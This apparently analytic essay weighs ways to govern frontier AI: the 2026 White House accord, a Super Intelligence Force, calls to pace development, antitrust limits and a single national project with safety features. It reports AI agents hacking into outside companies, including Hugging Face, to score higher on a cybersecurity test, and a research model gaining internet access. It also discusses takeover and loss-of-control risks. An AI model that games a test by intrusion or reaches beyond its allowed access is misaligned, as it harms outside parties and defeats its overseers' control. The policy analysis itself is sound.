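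The episode is partly encouraging for this design because it showed that the American government could still take the leading model away from its developer at short notice, without owning any of the company. But the government acted without a published standard, from which Anthropic could have learned what to fix and everyone else could have learned what the danger was. Like the June order, the controls applied to finished models and did not limit what companies train.

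### The White House accord

On 29 September executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the short text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
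2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. According to the text, it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

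The accord goes further than the June order in that its first layer applies during training, but it is weak on enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, counts 308 words in the accord and finds no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, until the companies agree on standards, its own tests. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir, among others, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

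Some supporters overstate what the accord requires. Its quoted wording calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, who might visit once a year. Joel Thayer, a policy adviser writing in Townhall, credits it with getting developers to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories, but Anthropic and OpenAI promised continuing access separately. AI Central complains that the signatories already had all four layers. If so, complying costs them nothing extra, while a later law modeled on the accord would be expensive for smaller competitors.

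The promise might still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating how OpenAI and Anthropic disclose and contain dangerous behaviour by their models. If a company publicly claimed to have these controls and did not, the FTC might have a case. Such enforcement comes only after something has gone wrong, which is a serious drawback if the failure could be irreversible.

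### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a post on 4 October, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

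The Force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

Its mandate combines supervision with promotion. Trump's post puts it in charge of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials with that task have a reason to resist any limit that might let China catch up. According to AI Central, Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. He may be right about some of their motives, but with that view he is unlikely to advocate the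 limits they propose.

A comprehensive set of binding rules would require an act of Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide for federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. In November, Anthropic's chief executive was still proposing what such a law should contain.

### Whether competitors can slow down together

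The demand for a slower pace came largely from inside the industry. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Over 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter on pacing frontier AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this, which do not yet exist.

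Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face incident showed how a group of agents could attack targets unrelated to its task. He warned that a more capable but equally misaligned group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from current models, and he expected that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

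The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic has committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also backs controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft, because he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States.

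Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to DeepMind's call for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent auditing but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives.

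Companies can easily agree in public to slow down, but whether they do so depends on their incentives. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing to race whatever the others do, so a promise to slow down is worthless without a penalty for breaking it. But Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If it means this, and the others feel the same way, they are in an assurance game, in which each company would prefer that they all slow down but would race rather than slow down alone. Reliable inspection could then be enough, because a company that could see its rivals keeping to the agreed pace would want to keep to it too. Nobody outside the companies knows which game they are playing, and it may change as superintelligence gets closer, so an agreement should provide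 for penalties as well as inspection.

OpenAI has since shown that one company can briefly stop on its own. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. It also says it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is the position of a player who lacks assurance.

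By a rough calculation, this was a small step. The evaluation institute METR has found that the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. If OpenAI's progress had followed that trend and stopped entirely for eleven days, the longest tasks its models could complete would have been about 6% shorter than otherwise. The extra year or two that Amodei wants equals three to six doublings, or tasks eight to 64 times as long. A company that gave up that much on its own would soon have no frontier models, so a slowdown of that length needs a common rule like the one in Gan's model.

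Neither the American nor the Chinese government has helped so far. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

### Limits on speed and limits on level

By November both leading companies had made more definite proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and general measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that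 Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for policy because a speed limit makes sense only if the problem can be solved in the time it gains.

OpenAI would limit how far AI may exceed people, because it argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to be how well people can follow what a model is doing (its "monitorability"), because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

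To locate the thresholds, OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the actual words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

Suppose a text has two words, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing each word from four equally likely ones. A better model has a lower perplexity.

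Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is attractive as a common measure because it is a single number that a developer can calculate during training, before anyone uses the model. But it fits pre-training best, because that is where models learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning, better tools or a larger team of agents can greatly improve performance on tasks without improving text prediction. A company could also lower its score by training on the test texts, so an outsider would have to keep them secret. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, which lets rivals compare themselves but does not bind anyone.

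OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would decide whether a threshold had been passed. The company acknowledges that applying the standards will take judgment and says society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Without an authority to decide when a threshold had been passed, each company would interpret the limit for itself, just when it had the most to lose from a strict interpretation.

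### What antitrust law allows

American companies that agreed on such limits among themselves might be breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, a test known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks very much like one.

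Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, and Section 1 hardly applies.
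- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it per se.

Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more dependable, but they would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Frontier AI may be different in kind, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to advise it on the risk of years of litigation and damages of three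 times the loss.

Amodei therefore wants the government to grant antitrust waivers. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Whether companies need one depends on how they cooperate. They can probably share methods for monitoring models, or admit the same evaluators, without much antitrust risk, because neither restricts what they produce. An agreement not to train beyond a certain threshold does restrict what they produce, so OpenAI's own proposal would raise antitrust problems if the companies adopted it as a private contract.

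Thayer argues that the White House accord should end the request for an exemption. This argument holds only if the companies want nothing beyond the accord, which contains no joint limit that would need protection. If they did agree on a limit, the president's informal approval would not protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

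The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an earlier article in Lawfare suggested. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, however. A statute would solve the problem more completely, because a company that stops when the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A statute would also address the reasonable fear that companies could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion, because Congress would set the conditions instead of the competitors.

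### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Competing projects could also become one by private agreement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project was aligned with human values and safety-conscious. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

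Such a promise reduces competition when the race is most dangerous. If the runner-up joins the leader, the gap to the next competitor widens. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap lets the leader take more care. No government has to act, and the companies can compete until one of them is close to building superintelligence.

OpenAI's clause about ceasing to compete with a rival and assisting it instead is much weaker in practice. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough, and it may be the least suited to judge, since accepting that a rival qualifies would mean giving up its own business. The clause also depends on there being a clear leader. When two or three companies are months apart and each expects to succeed soon, none of them has to regard another as the project to assist. An agreement between companies to stop competing would also raise the same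 antitrust problem as a joint pause.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. OpenAI does not mention it in its November proposal and supports a different arrangement, in which developers must keep competing, commercially and nationally, while they work together on common standards. It also wants an industry in which many companies can succeed. The proposal was a good opportunity for OpenAI to reaffirm the promise if it expected to honour it. A plan for avoiding a race would do better to treat the promise as a statement of what OpenAI intended in 2018.

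### Supervision from abroad

Other governments have less power over these companies but have asked for more supervision than the US government provides. On 21 September the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a joint statement that 20 countries and the European Union endorsed. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that the signatories want developers to test systems before release and admit independent evaluators, governments to build common safety standards, and members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are among the signatories, but the United States, China and India did not sign. In an open letter in October, scientists also called for an international body.

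The two most important absentees, the United States and China, have nearly all the relevant hardware. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A new body without these two countries would therefore have little to inspect, though it could still prepare definitions, tests and a system for reporting incidents.

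Two precedents suggest how quickly such preparation might lead to binding rules. Experts at the United Nations began work on cybersecurity in 2004 and agreed on eleven norms in 2015, which remain voluntary. Governments moved faster on ozone. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding limits, but scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer within weeks, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. The Korea Times article takes this as a model for AI. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because governments could see the ozone damage while they still had time to repair it, and a serious loss of control over AI might not leave them that time.

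PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle-sized countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, should make access to their combined markets conditional on compliance with common rules. Companies would have to accept tests before deployment and independent audits. This could work well for released products, since few companies would want to lose so many buyers, but it would give much less control over a model that a company keeps for its own research. Requiring companies to open their laboratories to inspection before they could sell anything would extend that control, though companies and the American government would resist it more strongly.

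### The case for competing companies

The main argument for this design is that several companies restrain each other. OpenAI argues in its own proposal that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and gives people choice. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, for example, customers could turn to other American developers. With a single national project, the same decision would have left them with nothing comparable.

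But those events also show that competition does much less to restrain the government. Within two weeks the government had restricted both leading companies, and neither resisted for long. They had little choice, because each depends on official goodwill and would not have gained from defending a rival. So several projects can still become instruments of one government if its powers are broad and its criteria are secret. This design needs a law limiting those powers as much as it needs limits on the companies.

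Amodei adds another benefit, a "race to the top". Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice too. OpenAI, for example, followed another company when it quickly promised to admit evaluators. Amodei concedes that the effect is strongest when the careful company leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Good practices also spread more easily when companies give up little to adopt them, as with admitting evaluators, which reduces secrecy somewhat but doesn't threaten a company's position as a long pause could.

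Supervision can also change as the technology does. In four months the administration tried voluntary access, export controls and an accord, and Thayer argues that the accord is better than years of rulemaking by slow agencies. A merger would be much harder to reverse. The counterargument is that officials who can change the rules in a week can do so for bad reasons, and that Anthropic had no way to prepare for the June decision. A law could keep most of the flexibility by specifying who decides, what evidence they must use and what right of appeal exists, while letting technical staff set the thresholds.

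### Who sets the pace

The first objection is that nearly all the terms are voluntary. A company can leave an accord that has no penalties, and it is most likely to do so when it has a strong new model and a close rival. Defenders, including Amodei, answer that voluntary steps come first because laws are slow. Amodei also expects evaluators inside the companies to make voluntary standards easier to verify. There has been some progress since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked laboratories to pause large training runs for six months and none did. In 2026 one of them stopped for eleven days, but it was responding to its own emergency and made no commitment about the next one.

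A more fundamental objection is that the companies should not be choosing the speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader, and rules requiring large safety teams would benefit all the big companies because newcomers could not afford such teams.

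One answer is that a proposal can be good whatever its author hopes to gain. The danger from racing does not depend on Amodei's motives, and the 1,300 employees who asked for a slower pace included many at companies that were behind. This is a good argument for a limit, but not for letting the leading companies write it. They would choose the measure, the threshold and the exceptions, and each choice could favour them without making anyone safer. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the tests and by applying strict rules only above a high level of capability, so that small developers would avoid the cost.

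The regulator would need staff who understand the systems, a mandate that does not include keeping America ahead, and authority over training and internal use, where most of the acceleration now takes place. Congress could provide all this without merging any companies. If it does not, the companies will continue to set the pace themselves, with occasional interventions by a president who has said he does not want them to slow down.

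## A single national project

A government that does not want companies to decide how fast AI is developed could develop it itself, or own enough of the companies to overrule them. Americans have proposed both, some to reach AGI before China does and others to take the technology away from a few billionaires.

### Three proposals and a namesake

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission had in mind systems that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as The Washington Times (2024) quotes it, which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon would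 also give AI development a DX rating. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before all others. In an interview with Axios (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken also described a project that would work through contracts. The programme might therefore have left the companies separate and privately owned, despite its name. A year later, the commission's first recommendation was a new agency for export controls and sanctions. It put its recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

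In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner both predicted and recommended a government-led AGI project. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether they needed one, and that they would decide to commit fully. The companies would join more or less voluntarily, and their best researchers would move to a secure site. Officials are now asking the question, as he predicted, but nobody has announced such a project.

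The calls from the left came in 2026. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A company like Google would have to split its AI business from its other businesses. A commission of seven would manage the shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If the fund held the $7 trillion in the title, a 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

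Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes a passage in which Sanders also calls for the government to have half the board seats and the power to block harmful decisions. The bill would not strictly create a single project, because the companies would stay separate. But they would all have the same half-owner, which could hold them to a common pace, and in Gan's model that is as safe as a merger. With half the votes, the commission could stop a company's decision but not force one through, so it could not order the company to do safety research instead.

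Others on the left would go further. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that the case for more than half public ownership is stronger than most people realise. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) would take the companies and pay their owners nothing, because he sees control of such a dangerous technology as a question of sovereignty.

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to speed up science with AI. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the order compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, so that researchers can train specialised models and agents for fields such as fusion and materials. Unlike the commission's programme and Aschenbrenner's project, it does not aim at AGI, and it gives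 the public no shares in the companies. A later government could still use its computers for a national project.

### From a contract to a takeover

The main legal tool for a takeover is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities that those contracts need. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how this could produce a single project without nationalisation. The government would direct the large stocks of AI chips to its own project, so nobody else would have the computing power to train a frontier model. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

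A compulsory merger would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had given him no such power. A president who wanted to merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by force would probably need a new law. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Sanders estimates that half the industry would cost $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year. He avoids that cost by calling the transfer a tax. The companies would surely challenge that label in court, and Ackerman's confiscation would be even harder to defend.

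The U.S. government already owns parts of several companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) mentions a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the government unusual power over the company's operations. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that Trump has said he would look into stakes in AI companies too, and that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. Kalash adds that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. For governing superintelligence, the size of a stake matters less than whether it would let the government stop a training run.

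| Arrangement | Example | Could the government stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Priority contracts | The commission's DX rating | No, but it could pay for other work |
| Small stake without votes | One form of public stake that Kalash describes | No |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel | Only if its terms covered training |
| Half the voting shares | Sanders' bill | Yes, if the decision came to a vote |
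| Control of chips | The Defense Production Act | Yes, by withholding them |
| Full ownership | Ackerman's plan | Yes |

Threats can also work without any of these. During a contract dispute in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that the Act would let him force Anthropic to hand over its technology on the government's terms, according to Claw Times's summary of an article in *The Atlantic*. *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to scrap one of its founding principles on how its AI could be used. On 27 February, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw as an attempt to destroy it. A single national project would leave no separate company able to refuse the government's terms.

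The government can seize chips and weights, but it cannot easily make researchers work for it. More than 1,300 employees of the leading companies have already asked for a slower pace of development. A project that began with a seizure might lose many of the people who know the most about safety.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features to make a single US project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the United States should have one. The proposal draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but Hastings-Woodhouse does not report how many people took part, who they were or what they said, so readers cannot tell what the interviews contributed. Most of the support given for the features comes from precedents in other dangerous fields.

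The technicians who work with a model will usually notice a danger first, and their leaders may hear of it too late. A feature called information escalation would require technical teams to report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and each time effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, had grown by a set factor. If effective compute grew 64-fold, teams would report six times if the rule required a report at every doubling, but only twice if it required one at every sixfold increase. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used these two factors for their own tests when Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies.

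Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to settle the dispute, as a panel does at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

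Pause protocols are for dangers too urgent to wait for a panel. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, which would limit what a saboteur could do with a false alarm. The president could also order a halt.

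The project would also have fixed checkpoints before and after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and before it gained access to new systems. At each one, the developers would have to present a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a conclusive case for much more capable models, and concludes that pauses are likely.

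A civilian board of technical experts would judge these cases, so that leaders in a hurry could not simply overrule their staff. Congress would give the board the legal power to forbid a larger training run or the internal use of a new model, and the most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, at most three from the same party, but it can only make recommendations. Qualified members would also be harder to find in AI. Most of the 111 AI experts in a 2025 survey by Severin Field had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk.

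The board would depend on information from others, so Hastings-Woodhouse adds audit and risk monitoring. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one for Afghan reconstruction, would look for safety methods that only appear to work. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and do nothing else, because people who also manage a risk may let their aims distort the estimate. There is no established method for making such estimates, and a precise figure could give the board false confidence.

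A geopolitics division would track foreign progress and prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights, and a coup from inside the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster.

If both powers later wanted to stop, each would need proof that the other had stopped. A verification project, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, would work on ways to detect secret training runs and on chips that block forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of such chips would take about 18 months of concerted work. Foreign scientists could take part, since the work would reveal little about the models. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions.

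The remaining feature is a plan for automated research, meant to keep an intelligence explosion from moving too fast for people to supervise. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The plan would limit how much AI could speed up research, specify what authority AI may never have, and list safety problems for AI to work on.

These features would protect better against accidents than against abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power mostly outside the paper's scope, and the plan for responding to a coup assumes that somebody loyal could still carry it out. If Congress copied the nuclear board, the president who controlled the project would also nominate the people meant to restrain it.

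### How few people knew about the bomb

The original Manhattan Project had almost none of these protections. In 1944 officials briefed seven leaders of Congress, three from the House and four from the Senate, because they needed money for the project without a debate. It eventually cost about $2 billion. More than 500 other members could vote on the budget, but almost none knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, who was leading a Senate inquiry into wartime spending, stopped asking about the project in 1943 at the request of the Secretary of War. He received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

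Outside advice on the Manhattan Project came late, and the government did not have to follow it. The government set up the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group, about two months before the first test. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that four physicists advised the committee but were not full members. In the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, other scientists on the project disagreed with the physicists' advice on using the bomb against Japan, but neither document changed the decision.

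The Manhattan Project also outlived its original purpose. It began out of fear of a German bomb, and in late 1944 American investigators found documents showing that Germany was far from building one. Almost everyone except the physicist Joseph Rotblat kept working on the project. Several scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. This is the best historical argument for a separate division to assess rivals, although a correct assessment helps only if someone is prepared to stop because of it.

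The Manhattan Project was hidden more successfully from Congress than from the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained detailed designs. An AI project would start with stronger oversight laws. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the report must become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. For a superintelligence project, that exception could cover nearly everything of interest.

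### Why a rival might attack

Other countries would have to decide whether to let an American project finish. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, respectively a safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company, think they would not. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence invites sabotage. The argument has four premises:

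1. The first state to control a superintelligence could dominate the rest, or the rest would believe so.
2. They would notice the attempt in time, since it needs enormous data centres.
3. They would accept great risks to avoid domination.
4. They have the means to stop the project, from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missiles.

If all four hold, a bid for monopoly leads to sabotage and, if that fails, perhaps to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it could deter any state from trying.

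A simple calculation shows how the premises work together. Let *q* be the chance that the project would succeed if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* the rival's loss under a foreign monopoly, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack pays when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

With *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.4 and *L* = 100, the left side is 20, so the rival attacks if the cost is below 20. If the attack were half as likely to work, the cost would have to be below 10. The rival decides using its own estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong.

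Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that a rival would hold back. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, so *q* and *L* look small to them. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so *C* is enormous, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop an activity that looks harmless. Yet states have fought preventive wars, and the United States risked a nuclear one in the Cuban missile crisis. An official national project would also make the activity look less harmless, because a government that announced a new Manhattan Project would be telling its rivals that it took superintelligence seriously and meant to have it first.

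The fourth premise is weaker. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and missiles that destroyed a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who made them. Rivals also need to know when to act. They can count missiles, but assessments of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so a state might attack over a false alarm or wait until an intelligence explosion was nearly over. Even a deterrent that has worked for years can fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will hold forever.

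Given these objections, a national project is more likely to survive, but not much safer to attempt. If neither side can tell who is ahead, both may enter a crisis expecting to win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for such a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues add that a country that races faces a "triple risk": it may lose, cause a war, or build something that nobody controls. They quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who fear that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety and for the public to discuss the danger. Rendall and colleagues' argument also applies to competing companies, but companies do not command armies, and a government can more easily claim that national survival justifies the risk.

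### Whether a lead would buy time

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would reduce haste, because the United States could "cash in" part of it to spend time on alignment during the intelligence explosion. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the first claim.

This is less comforting because the lead would probably be short. If a secret national project kept Chinese laboratories from learning from American work, the lead might grow to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimated. One extra year for alignment, the least that Amodei wants, would use up nearly all of it, and the government would have to take that year when the pressure to finish was greatest.

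Rendall and colleagues question the rest of the plan, which assumes that China would not attack before the project succeeded, and that the United States could then intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it at an acceptable cost. The plan also assumes that American leaders would use their advantage for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a foreign dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly on it could also keep a dictator in power permanently in the United States.

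A national project could reduce one of these dangers without giving up its lead. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods in the same way, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. But some of these methods also make a model more useful, and a government that thought it was in a race would hesitate to publish those.

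### The case against a government owner

Advocates of free markets object even to a project that provokes nobody. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" versions, in which the public owns shares or receives part of the profits. Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that people find out through competition. Officials who owned the companies would, in Thierer's view, decide on political grounds which firms, methods and uses deserved support. Thierer would use broad taxes and general regulation instead.

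The argument for competition is strong when applied to products, since a ministry would probably not have invented most of what people now do with AI. But competition relies on trial and error, which works only while people survive the failures. The argument also counts against a single private winner, which would end competition as surely as a state monopoly would.

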